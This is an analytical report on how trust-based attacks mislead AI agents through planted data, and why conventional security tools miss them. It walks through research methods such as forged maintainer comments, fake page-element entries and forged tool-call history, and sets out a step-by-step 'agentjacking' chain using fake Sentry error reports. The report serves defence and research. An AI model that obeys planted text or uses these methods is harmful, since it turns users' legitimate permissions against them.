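# Security monitoring gaps for trust-based attacks on AI agents

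## AI agents and the security tools that watch them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on the results. One tool might run commands on a computer, while another searches the web or updates a customer record. To make agents useful, companies give them permissions on working systems. An attacker can exploit those permissions without breaking in, by planting false data where an agent will read it. The agent treats the data as genuine and does harm using permissions it legitimately holds. Most security software is designed to detect intruders, or people doing what they have no permission to do. How well it can detect a misled agent, and what organizations should add if it cannot, are disputed questions. The answers depend on how agents work and what each security tool records.

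### The agent loop

Suppose an online shop uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software, and one report is about a crash at checkout. A developer asks a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, to find and fix the cause. Sentry suggests nearly the same request, "Diagnose issue PROJECT-123 and propose solutions", to customers who have just connected an agent to their account.

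The agent consists of a model, which takes in and produces text, and a program around it called the harness. The harness assembles the model's input, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, and feeds back the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that OpenAI's harness starts by building a prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the name of the current directory, and, last, the developer's request. The prompt and everything that later steps add to it make up the agent context, which is all the text the model takes in when it produces its next step.

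The model's reply is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. For the checkout crash, the first reply would probably be a request to fetch the error report from Sentry. The harness makes the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next reply might request the source file named in the report, and the harness adds the file's contents to the prompt too. The model might then request an edit, a run of the company's tests, and perhaps another edit if a test still fails. The loop stops when the model replies with a message to the developer instead of a tool call. According to Bolin, there can be hundreds of tool calls before that happens.

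The developer wrote only one sentence of this text. The rest came from configuration files, source code, command output and an outside service, and each tool call depends on what the earlier ones returned. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the text of the error report is still there when the model chooses a command ten steps later. Once the conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaces the history with a summary. Claude Code does the same, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens.

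Claude Code also writes every message, tool use and result to a file on the developer's machine. An ordered record like this is called a trace, and it is usually the most complete account available of what an agent read before it acted.

### The Model Context Protocol and the agent's credentials

The agent reaches Sentry through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of its latest version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

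In the Model Context Protocol, the application that runs the agent is called the host. The host opens one client for each outside service, and each client connects to one server, a program that offers the service's functions as tools. According to the protocol's documentation, each server supplies a list of its tools with their names, descriptions and expected inputs, and the host gives the model a combined list from all its servers. When the model's output calls for a tool, the host routes the call to the right server and adds the result to the conversation.

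The Model Context Protocol is designed so that servers receive only the information they need, while the full conversation stays with the host. This keeps one service from reading what the user has told another. It also means that when Sentry's server receives a call for an error report, or for something else, it cannot check whether the call fits the task, because it does not have the developer's original request.

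The agent gets its authority from the developer's own login. When the agent first connects, a browser window opens, and the developer signs in to the company's Sentry account and grants the agent a set of permissions. The procedure follows OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a program act for a person without holding that person's password. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client's first request carries no credential, so the MCP server refuses it with a 401 status code and directs the client to an authorization server, where the user approves the connection. The authorization server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the client must attach to every later request. The token's scopes name the kinds of action it permits, such as reading files. On each request, the MCP server must check that the token is valid and names that server as its audience.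 If the scopes don't cover the request, the server should return a 403. The specification defines the client's role as making requests "on behalf of a resource owner", though it also allows clients to act on their own behalf.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the developer's own machine should take their credentials from settings already present in its environment. Scopes can also be broad. Customers who host Sentry themselves need a token that can read and write projects, teams and events, which is much more access than diagnosing one crash requires.

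An agent working on the developer's own computer may have no separate grant of access. Claude Code can run any command that the developer could type, within whatever limits the developer sets. In Manual mode, its harness requests approval before each file edit or shell command. In Auto mode, the default in recent versions, a second program called a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. Codex runs its own shell tool inside a sandbox, which restricts file and network access, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

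Some organizations keep credentials away from the agent. In its guidance on secure deployment, Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the agent's environment that adds the key to each outgoing request, so the agent never holds the key and cannot leak it. However, the agent can still send requests, and the proxy will add the key to any request the proxy's rules allow.

Whichever route an agent's request takes, it usually reaches the service with a person's or a company's authority. The cyber defence specialist Valenzuela observes in *The Agent Identity Problem* that agents use the same kinds of token and scope as legitimate users and call the same interfaces.

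### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means planting text to make an agent that reads it act against its user's intent. Anthropic gives the example of a README, the introductory file in a software project. If it contains unusual instructions, a coding agent that reads it may incorporate them into its actions. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computer, only to something the agent will read. In one demonstration, researchers used the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent received it through an MCP calendar server, and a second tool on the same machine could execute code. A fake error report would also work.

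The attack exploits how an agent's context is put together. In conventional software, programmers fix the sequence of operations in code and keep it apart from untrusted data. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent's sequence of operations takes shape while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside observations. Language models follow instructions they find in content and, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool descriptions, cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones an attacker has embedded in a web page or an email. An agent caught this way is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf.

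Elsewhere in its documentation, Anthropic describes prompt injection more narrowly, as an attempt to override or manipulate an assistant's instructions. The broader sense also includes planted text that gives no orders but states something false, which the agent then relies on.

### What each security tool observes

Large organizations run several kinds of security software, and most of these products are older than AI agents. Nearly all of them would record some part of the developer's session.

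Identity and access management (IAM) establishes who is acting (authentication), then decides whether that identity may perform a given action on a given resource (authorization). Sentry's server does this on a small scale each time it checks the agent's token.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on endpoints, which are networked devices such as laptops, phones and servers. An executive order of May 2021 directed the US government to adopt EDR. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a memorandum that guides agencies in carrying out the order, defines EDR as continuous real-time monitoring combined with automated, rule-based response. Tenable's *Endpoint detection and response (EDR)* describes detailed records of the programs that start, the exact commands, changes to files, and network connections.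 According to IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?*, the software searches these records for evidence of known or suspected threats. On the developer's laptop, it would log the test command and the edited source file.

A web application firewall (WAF) inspects requests before they reach a website or web service. It is traditionally used to catch known forms of attack, such as database code typed into a login form. The July 2026 version of MCP makes agent traffic easier for a WAF to handle. Every request over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header, so the firewall can route and count calls without opening the message body, although it can't see what the agent asked the tool to do from the header alone.

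Data loss prevention (DLP) tools inspect outgoing content and stop sensitive material from leaving the network. They would flag the developer's session only if the agent sent out something that matched a description of protected data, such as customers' card numbers.

Security information and event management (SIEM) systems gather the logs that all these other products write. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a well-configured SIEM correlates the logs and applies rules, filters and a predefined baseline of normal network activity, and most products add current intelligence about attackers. A SIEM can analyse only the logs it receives. In the Directorate's example, an organization that collects logs from ten of its twelve directory servers misses events on the other two. An agent's trace can also be missed. Claude Code first writes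 the trace to a file on one person's machine, and it enters the SIEM only if somebody arranges to send it there.

User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), or behaviour baselining, models normal behaviour for each account or machine and flags departures from it. Many organizations run it within their SIEM. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends baselining to detect intruders who "live off the land" by using legitimate tools already on a system, though it admits that such activity remains difficult to identify. Valenzuela proposes extending the method to agents by profiling each agent's request volume, typical calls, usual destinations and hours of activity.

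| Tool | What it sees | What it compares that with | What raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | The identity behind a request, the action and the resource | The permissions that administrators or users have granted | A failed login, or a request outside those permissions |
| EDR | Programs, commands, file changes and network connections on a computer | Known attack techniques and suspicious patterns of activity | A match, such as a known malicious program or an odd chain of commands |
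| WAF | Requests arriving at a web service | Rules that describe known attacks, and limits on traffic | A request that fits a rule or exceeds a limit |
| DLP | The content of files and messages on their way out | Descriptions of sensitive data and of where it may go | Sensitive content bound for a forbidden destination |
| SIEM | Logs from many systems, including the other tools | Correlation rules, a baseline of normal activity, intelligence about attackers | A combination of events that meets a rule or departs from the baseline |
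| UEBA | The activity of each user, machine or service over time | The past behaviour of that account or of similar ones | A large enough departure, such as a new destination or a jump in volume |

### Permission and suspicion

Only IAM is access control in the strict sense. It enforces rules set in advance about who may do what, and it gives every request a definite answer. The other five look for signs of an attack and respond when content or behaviour resembles something harmful, whatever permissions the person has. An administrator with every right in the company can still set off a DLP alarm by mailing out the customer list. Some of these five tools can intervene as well as report. A WAF can drop a request, DLP can stop a message, and EDR can respond automatically to a threat.

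The two kinds of tool also fail differently. If IAM lets a harmful request through, either the check has a flaw or the policy permitted the request, in which case the tool worked as intended. A detector judges activity by what it resembles, so even when it works as intended, it misses some attacks and raises some false alarms. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that weak rules in a SIEM miss real incidents, while too many logs and false alarms tire analysts until they overlook important alerts. It finds the second problem more common.

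Warnings about AI agents often group tools that check permissions with tools that detect attacks. For example, SecurityInfoWatch's *7 Blind Spots AI Agents Create for Security Teams*, written by the marketing chief of a company that sells endpoint protection, lists identity tools alongside EDR, SIEM and DLP. But a permission check that allows a permitted action has a different fault from a detector that misses an attack, and needs a different fix.

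The controls inside an agent's own software also divide into those that enforce rules and those that judge risk. A rule that forbids Claude Code a certain command is enforcement, whereas the classifier in Auto mode judges risk, although it can also block. In MCP, a server can label a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels neither enforce rules nor judge risk, but clients commonly use them to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it, so under the specification, clients should distrust labels from any server they do not already trust. According to the Model Context Protocol post, developers who need a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out should get it from network controls or a sandbox.

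## How misleading an agent differs from breaking in

In an access-based attack, someone gains permissions they should not have, for example by stealing a password, or exceeds the ones they were given. In a trust-based attack, the attacker misleads an agent that already has the needed permissions, so nobody's permissions change. "Trust-based" is a descriptive label, not a settled term. Researchers discuss the same attacks as prompt injection, as a way around authorization, or as a variant of the confused deputy problem.

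### A break-in and a deception compared

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 was access-based, although an AI tool played some part in it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the incident report Binance published five days later. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that contained malware. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and put him through several rounds of interviews at a company that did not exist. The coding test they asked him to download also contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of the systems of two wallet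 developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets, and emptied the first five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

That description does not make the AI tool's role clear. The attackers may have planted false data for it to read, or they may have operated it from the engineer's computer, just as the engineer himself could. Only planting false data would be a trust-based attack. The other steps depended on malware, stolen credentials and deceiving people.

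*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) demonstrates an attack that misleads a coding agent. A developer wants to fix an error that users of an open-source project are discussing on GitHub, where programmers share code and strangers can comment. The developer tells the agent to apply a fix only if one of the project's maintainers recommends it. An attacker has posted a comment written so that the agent's model reads part of it as a separate comment by a maintainer. That part recommends a command, and the agent runs it on the developer's computer.

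The Binance attackers worked for five months and had to take over several computers, while the GitHub attacker needs only an account that can post comments. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the agent or the user's request, and that the agent, its tools and the services it reads are all benign and correctly built. But the attacker must know how the agent's data is formatted and then wait for somebody to send an agent to the right page. What the attacker can achieve also depends on permissions that someone else chose.

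Both attacks can pass a permission check, but for different reasons. Stolen credentials pass because the check wrongly assumes that the person using them is the person they were meant for. In the GitHub case, the check is correct that the developer's own agent is running a command on the developer's own machine, with permission to do so. The attack breaks a rule that the developer typed into the request, to follow only maintainers, but the operating system has no record of that rule. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between identifying the agent behind a request and deciding whether it may take that action for that person and task. Even with a valid token, the agent may be going beyond what the user delegated to it.

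The evidence is also in different places. A break-in leaves malware on a laptop or a login from an unfamiliar machine, and Binance did catch the first infection. After the GitHub attack, the most important evidence is the text of a comment and who wrote it. An investigator with the agent's trace could find the comment, compare it with the page on GitHub and see that no maintainer had recommended anything. A command log would show the command but not the forged recommendation behind it.

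Defending against a break-in means keeping credentials away from the wrong people and revoking them when that fails. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026) reports that after the theft Binance rebuilt its systems and decommissioned credentials connected with the affected engineers. Revoking the agent's token would not fix the weakness the GitHub attacker used, because a new token would carry the same permissions and another forged comment would work just as well. The developer has to limit what the agent can do or control which data can influence its choices.

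Real incidents can combine access-based and trust-based steps. If an attacker steals a maintainer's GitHub password and posts bad advice from that account, the theft is access-based and the effect on the agent is trust-based. GitHub would show the maintainer as the comment's author, so checking where the comment came from would not help. A trust-based step can also lead to an access-based one. Once the agent has run an attacker's command, the attacker's code is on the developer's machine and can steal credentials. The two labels are therefore more useful for the steps of an attack than for whole incidents.

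### The confused deputy

Programs misused valid authority long before there were AI agents. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on which language features people used to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to the file, which it did, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

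Hardy finds no faulty line of code in the compiler. It could refuse to write debugging output to its own directory, but somebody with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and a list of forbidden files would need updating whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its special permission. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own permission, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file.

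Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and authorizes its holder to use it. With capabilities, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses its own capability for the statistics. A customer without access to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it, even if they know the file's name.

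An agent that reads strangers' comments with a developer's permissions is in a similar position to the compiler. Surapani and colleagues call prompt injection a confused-deputy variant in which untrusted content uses the human user's authority. They distinguish two easily confused graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, from the user through the company that runs the agent to the agent and its tools. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. GitHub appears in both because the agent needs authority to use it and also reads text strangers have written there. To make a sound decision about a tool call, a system would check the delegation graph for what authority is available and the provenance graph for whether the content behind the call is entitled to use it. Agents' current access tokens describe their permissions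 but do not identify the comment that led to a request.

Capabilities would solve only part of the agent's problem. They would prevent a comment from getting the agent to use a file that the developer never gave it. But if the task requires a broad power, such as running commands, the agent must hold that capability, and the attacker only has to influence how the agent uses it.

### Biba's integrity model

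A model of what may influence a program already existed when Hardy wrote his essay. K. J. Biba set it out in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. The military security models of the time protected secrecy by giving each program and file a security level. A program could read only files at or below its own level and write only to files at or above it, so information never moved to a lower level.

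Biba pointed out that these rules do nothing to keep information correct. His example was a database of interstate transportation routes, which many ordinary programs might use. It would not need to be secret, but military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency. Everyone should be able to read the database but almost no one should be able to change it, and a single secrecy level cannot express both requirements.

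He therefore assigned a second rating, the integrity level, and reversed the rules. Write i(s) for the integrity level of a program s, and i(o) for that of a file or other object o. Under the strict integrity policy:

- s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o)
- s may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s)

A further rule lets a program call on another program only if the other's level is no higher than its own. Biba proved that, under these rules, information cannot move from a low-integrity file to a high-integrity one, however many programs pass it along. Whenever a program reads one file and writes to another, the second file's level is equal to or lower than the first's, and the same holds at every later step. Secrecy models restrict what a program may read to protect the information, whereas Biba's model does so to protect the program and everything it later writes to.

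Biba's report for MITRE lists "the supplying of false data" among the ways that one part of a computer system can sabotage another. It compares direct sabotage to an attack with a knife, and indirect sabotage, in which a program relies on data that a malicious program has altered, to poison in somebody's food. Biba wrote that to stop indirect sabotage, the system must determine the ultimate source of information and the path it took each time a program uses that information. This is close to what security researchers now call provenance. He concluded that access control lists, which record which users may read or change a file, could not provide this assurance. Such a list can establish that an authorized user changed a file, but not where that user's information came from.

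Under Biba's strict policy, an agent trusted to edit the company's code could not read public comments, which makes the GitHub task impossible. Biba also described less strict policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its own level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. The agent could read the comments but would then lose the right to change the code. Biba disliked this behaviour because a program could cut itself off from files it needed and could recover only by starting again. His ring policy lets a program read anything and restricts only what it may change, and the program itself has to validate what it reads.

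Ordinary coding agents follow something like the ring policy. They read whatever the task leads them to, and the language model mostly does the validation. Biba expected somebody to verify that a program with this freedom would not corrupt its own data. No comparable proof exists for a language model that reads a web page.

### Formal definitions for agents

Biba's levels belong to programs and files, but whether an agent's action is legitimate also depends on what the user asked for. An agent may delete the same file, after reading the same words, as part of a cleanup that the user requested or because a stranger wanted the data gone. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, therefore define security as a relation between an action and its context. The context consists of the user's prompt, the actions and results so far, the agent's stored memory,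 the state of outside systems, the sources that are currently authenticated, and a graph of which sources may access or influence which others. An action is secure if it has four properties, which they illustrate with an agent that finds recipes and orders ingredients:

- **Task alignment:** the user's objective is a permitted one, and the steps so far serve it. The agent violates this if it starts shopping for a new pan.
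- **Action alignment:** the individual action serves the objective. Looking up the user's medical records in order to suggest a recipe does not.
- **Source authorization:** the instructions behind the action came from an authenticated source, such as the user.
- **Data isolation:** information moves only where the permission graph allows. One user's grocery budget must not appear in a reply to another user.

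To test these properties, a system would need to determine which inputs acted as instructions, where each input came from, and whether an action serves the objective. Siu and colleagues assign these tasks to "oracle functions", ideal functions that real defences can only approximate. Determining which inputs acted as instructions is an unsolved problem in interpretability, the study of how models produce their outputs. Determining where each input came from would require tracking information through a neural network.

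Indirect prompt injection is prompt injection through outside content, such as web pages and emails. It occurs when an agent follows input from an unauthenticated source as an instruction and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. A recipe that tells the agent to bake at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but following it serves the user's objective, so it is not an injection. If a summarizing agent follows an email's instruction to send all customer data to an outside address, both conditions are met.

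One of Siu and colleagues' own examples does not fit their combined formula. A recipe page contains a line telling the agent to pay with the card ending in 9876. They count this as a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though paying for ingredients serves the task. But the formula allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, and it separately requires every secure action to serve the task, so the source condition can never fail on its own. The payment would count as secure unless the permission graph forbade it. The definition of indirect prompt injection also excludes this case.

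The gap matters for trust-based attacks, in which the harmful action often looks like part of the task. Detection then depends on judging whether the action serves the user's objective. An ideal oracle could use the fact that no maintainer wrote the GitHub comment, while a practical substitute may have only the text that misled the agent.

The framework by Siu and colleagues also defines the confused deputy, more narrowly than Hardy did, as an agent that uses its own permission to access a resource for an authenticated user who lacks that permission. Their example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries and gets them from an agent with access to the personnel database. The customer who overwrote Tymshare's billing file also fits this definition. But Hardy described a program that cannot keep apart the authority it gets from different sources, which can happen even when the person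 giving the order has permission. In the GitHub case, the developer has every permission the agent uses, and the attacker is not an authenticated user. Checking the agent's requests against the user's permissions would therefore stop the salary request but not the attack through the forged comment.

Some false data doesn't look like an instruction. In an example of what Siu and colleagues call memory poisoning, an agent reads a malicious document and stores the statement that a user named Alice has temporary administrator rights to all databases. In a later session, Alice asks for data she has no right to see, and the agent retrieves the statement and gives her the data.

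### Agent data injection

Choi and colleagues describe one way to make false data convincing. They divide an agent's context into instructions and data, then divide the data into trusted and untrusted parts. Trusted data is what the tool or the agent generates by its own logic. In an email, this includes the sender's address and the message ID, which the mail service supplies. Untrusted data is whatever an attacker can control, such as the subject line and the body. The agent receives both kinds in a single block of text.

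Let I stand for the instructions, T for the trusted data, U for the untrusted data and A for the text that the attacker adds. The attacker can place A only inside U, which is written here as U + A. In an instruction injection, the model's output is almost the same as if the attacker's text had been among the instructions:

LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I + A, (T, U))

In an agent data injection, the output is almost the same as if that text had been among the trusted data:

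LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U))

The attacker does the same thing in an instruction injection and an agent data injection. An instruction injection makes the agent work on the attacker's task, whereas after an agent data injection it continues with the user's task but relies on the attacker's data. Most defences built to catch planted instructions therefore give little protection against agent data injection.

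The definition does not cover every lie. An applicant might hide invented work experience in a résumé to influence an AI screening tool. The model correctly identifies the text as part of the résumé and accepts the claim. Choi and colleagues exclude such cases because the model has not mistaken untrusted data for trusted data. They still count as trust-based attacks in this report when the tool is an agent that acts on the false claim.

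#### Why a model misreads boundaries

Tools usually return data in a format with delimiters, the characters that mark where one item ends and the next begins. JSON, a common format, puts names and values in quotation marks and each record in braces. If someone types a quotation mark into a comment, the tool "escapes" it by adding a backslash to show that it is part of the comment. Parsers, the conventional programs that read such files, follow this rule every time. Older attacks such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database code into a form, succeed only if the planted characters match the real delimiters exactly, so escaping is a standard protection against them.

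A language model has no such rule. It infers the structure of text from how the text looks, so it can take a sequence for a boundary even when a parser would not. Choi and colleagues use the term "probabilistic delimiter injection" for attacks that exploit this. Escaping does not stop them. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, escaped quotation marks worked in 41.8% of attempts. Substitutes that no parser would accept worked about as often, including dollar signs in place of quotation marks, which succeeded 38.8% of the time.

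Across six models, a complete fake record fooled the model in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose fields that did not form a valid record. The models seem to respond more to whether the planted text resembles a whole entry than to its exact punctuation.

#### Three demonstrations

The first demonstration used agents that operate a web browser. When a user asks for a summary of product reviews, the agent converts the page into a simplified list and gives each button and piece of text a number. The model chooses a number, and the agent's software clicks the matching element on the page. The attacker posts a review containing text that looks like a list entry for a button to read more, but with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When the model requests a click to read the rest of the review, the agent buys the product. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude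 in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which labels elements with random codes that an attacker cannot easily predict.

The forged maintainer comment misled Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. As the developer had asked, these agents generally refused to run a command that an ordinary user suggested openly. The attack succeeded because they applied the developer's rule to a forged name and role.

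In the third test, the attacker forged part of the agent's own history. A developer asks the agent to review a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, and to merge it if it is safe. The agent first fetches the description, which the attacker wrote, and would normally fetch the code next. The description imitates that second step, including a tool call and a result showing harmless code. The model acts as if it has already fetched the code, finds nothing wrong, and has the agent merge the real change, which is malicious. The same three coding agents failed this test, even though they asked the user for approval before merging. To imitate a tool call, an attacker must know how each agent marks its calls, and Choi and colleagues note that this can be hard to discover when the formatting happens on a company's servers.

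They reported the flaws before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, and Nanobrowser had not replied.

#### Success rates on six models

To find out how much of the problem comes from the models themselves, Choi and colleagues also tested six models without an agent. The 157 test cases imitated tool results such as emails, calendar entries, GitHub comments and web pages. The models had to answer simple questions about them, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer contained the planted data.

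| Model | Attack success rate, JSON | Attack success rate, web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The web attacks had an advantage because real browsing agents do not escape the characters that mark page elements, so the attacker could copy them exactly. With altered characters, the rate for GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to between 20.0% and 53.3%. The web percentages in the table are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that there were few web attacks, so the differences between models there deserve less weight than the finding that every model was vulnerable.

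Without an attack, the models correctly answered 97.8% to 100% of the web questions and 81.2% to 84.8% of the JSON questions, so poor reading ability in general does not explain the results. A larger model did not reliably help either, since GPT-5.2 did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

These models date from the second half of 2025, and all three companies have released newer ones since. GPT-5.2 already resisted nearly all planted instructions when Choi and colleagues tested it inside an agent, so training can evidently make a model much harder to command. The 2025 figures don't show whether training has also made the newer models better at telling a real boundary from a forged one.

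## The case that existing tools cannot see these attacks

In June 2026 the security company Tenet Security published an attack on coding agents that it named agentjacking. Its post, *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), describes the attack as "invisible to every security control" because each step uses access that somebody deliberately granted. If that is right, adding more of the usual tools will not help. Tenet has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since the post names the agent's runtime as the only place left to catch the attack and Tenet sells a sensor that runs inside the agent's process and flags unusual behaviour.

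### How agentjacking works

Some of the errors that Sentry collects come from the browsers of people visiting a customer's website. Each project therefore has a Data Source Name (DSN), a key that lets anyone holding it submit error reports but not read them. The key sits in the source code of the customer's web pages, and Sentry documents this as safe. While only people read the reports, a false one is mostly a nuisance. The chain that The Hacker News sets out from Tenet's research turns it into a way to run code:

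1. The attacker copies the DSN from the target's website.
2. The attacker uses the DSN to send Sentry a false error report. The sender controls most of its fields, including the error message.
3. The message contains Markdown, a simple notation for headings, tables and blocks of code. With it, the attacker lays out a "Resolution" section that looks like Sentry's own advice and recommends running a diagnostic package.
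4. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the project's unresolved Sentry issues. The agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server, which returns the attacker's text as ordinary tool output.
5. The agent runs the recommended command, which downloads the package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript software. The package then runs with the developer's full rights.

A malicious package could take cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private code repositories, and send them to the attacker.

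Hackread's *Agentjacking* classes this as instruction injection, since the planted text contains instructions on what to run. It also resembles agent data injection, because the agent is still working on the developer's task and the false remedy passes for guidance from Sentry. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that the agents ran the package even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. They may have taken the remedy for Sentry's own text, in which case such a warning would do little good. An agent that requests approval before each command would give the developer a chance to stop the attack, but the command would look like a routine diagnostic step.

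### Tenet's figures and Sentry's answer

Tenet found 2,388 organizations with keys that an attacker could use. HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code* reports that Tenet searched web pages, public code and Censys, a search engine for internet-connected systems. Only 71 of the organizations appeared in a ranking of the million most popular websites, so most were probably small. A stranger could plant a false report at any of the 2,388, but agentjacking also requires developers who connect an agent to Sentry. A search for public keys cannot show how many of the organizations have such developers.

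Tenet then planted reports whose suggested fix was to run a harmless package that Tenet had made. The package looked for secrets in the computer's settings, checked the sizes of configuration files and sent a summary to Tenet's server. According to HEAL Security, Tenet confirmed more than 100 cases in which a real agent ran the package. The agents' users included a Fortune 500 cloud company, a hosting provider and individual developers. Hackread adds that one was a technology company worth about $250 billion. The count of confirmed cases is Tenet's most persuasive figure because other people had set up these agents for their own work.

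The 85% success rate, which Infosecurity Magazine reports across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, is harder to interpret. It probably describes test installations, because an agent that read the false report and ignored it would have sent Tenet no message, so Tenet could count failures only where it could watch the agents itself. The press reports don't give the number of trials, so the rate is a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed against a randomly chosen company. It is also unclear whether any criminal has used the method, according to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*.

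Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter, but it blocks only one string from Tenet's test reports, so an attacker could get past it by wording the report differently.

Sentry has a point, because its service must accept error messages from software it knows nothing about, and a genuine message may contain a command. Sentry suggested that defenders instead put a filter between the tool's output and the model. Its MCP server could still mark outside text more clearly, but forged records fooled six models in Choi and colleagues' tests, which suggests that marking alone would not be reliable. Other services have the same weakness. TechSpective (2026) reports that Cloudflare and Datadog also use public keys for submitting data,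 and support tickets and GitHub issues carry strangers' text to agents without any key.

### What each tool would record

According to The Hacker News, Tenet says agentjacking gets past defences including IAM, WAF and EDR because the attack contains "nothing malicious to detect" and no unauthorized action. But the lack of unauthorized actions explains only why IAM doesn't flag the attack. WAF and EDR are detection tools, so their failure to flag it needs other explanations.

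**IAM.** Sentry's server can log that the developer's token requested an issue, which the token's scopes allow. On the laptop, the operating system checks that the developer's account may run programs. Both checks are correct, but neither covers who wrote the remedy. If the attacker later uses a stolen cloud key from another computer, the attack becomes access-based, and the cloud provider's records may show a login from an unfamiliar address, but only after the key has been stolen.

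The customer's WAF inspects requests arriving at the customer's own website. In agentjacking, the attacker sends the report to Sentry, and the agent collects it over an outgoing connection. The WAF raises no alert because the attack never passes through it, so the missing alert is not evidence that the attack is hard to recognize. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park, a researcher at the security vendor Trend Micro, describes an attacker who files a support ticket for an agent to read. This ticket would reach the WAF, but Park expects the WAF to let it through because it is ordinary prose, with none of the code fragments or malformed requests that the firewall's rules describe.

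**Endpoint detection and response (EDR)** software would record more of this attack than any other tool on the list. It can log the command that fetched the package, the program that issued the command, the files the package opened and its connection to the attacker's server. Zenity's *Your Security Stack Was Built for a Different Attacker* argues that this activity may not raise an alarm, because the agent is a legitimate program, developers run the same commands constantly, and there is no malware signature to match. The endpoint records also don't connect what the developer asked for with what the agent did. Zenity, like Tenet, sells security for agents.

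Zenity argues that data loss prevention (DLP) products watch email attachments, USB drives and unapproved cloud storage, so they miss a program sending the contents of a settings file in a web request. A DLP product that can inspect encrypted web traffic may still catch cloud keys, which often follow a recognizable pattern, unless the attacker's package scrambles them first. Tenet's own package gave DLP almost nothing to find because it sent a description of the exposed secrets instead of the secrets themselves.

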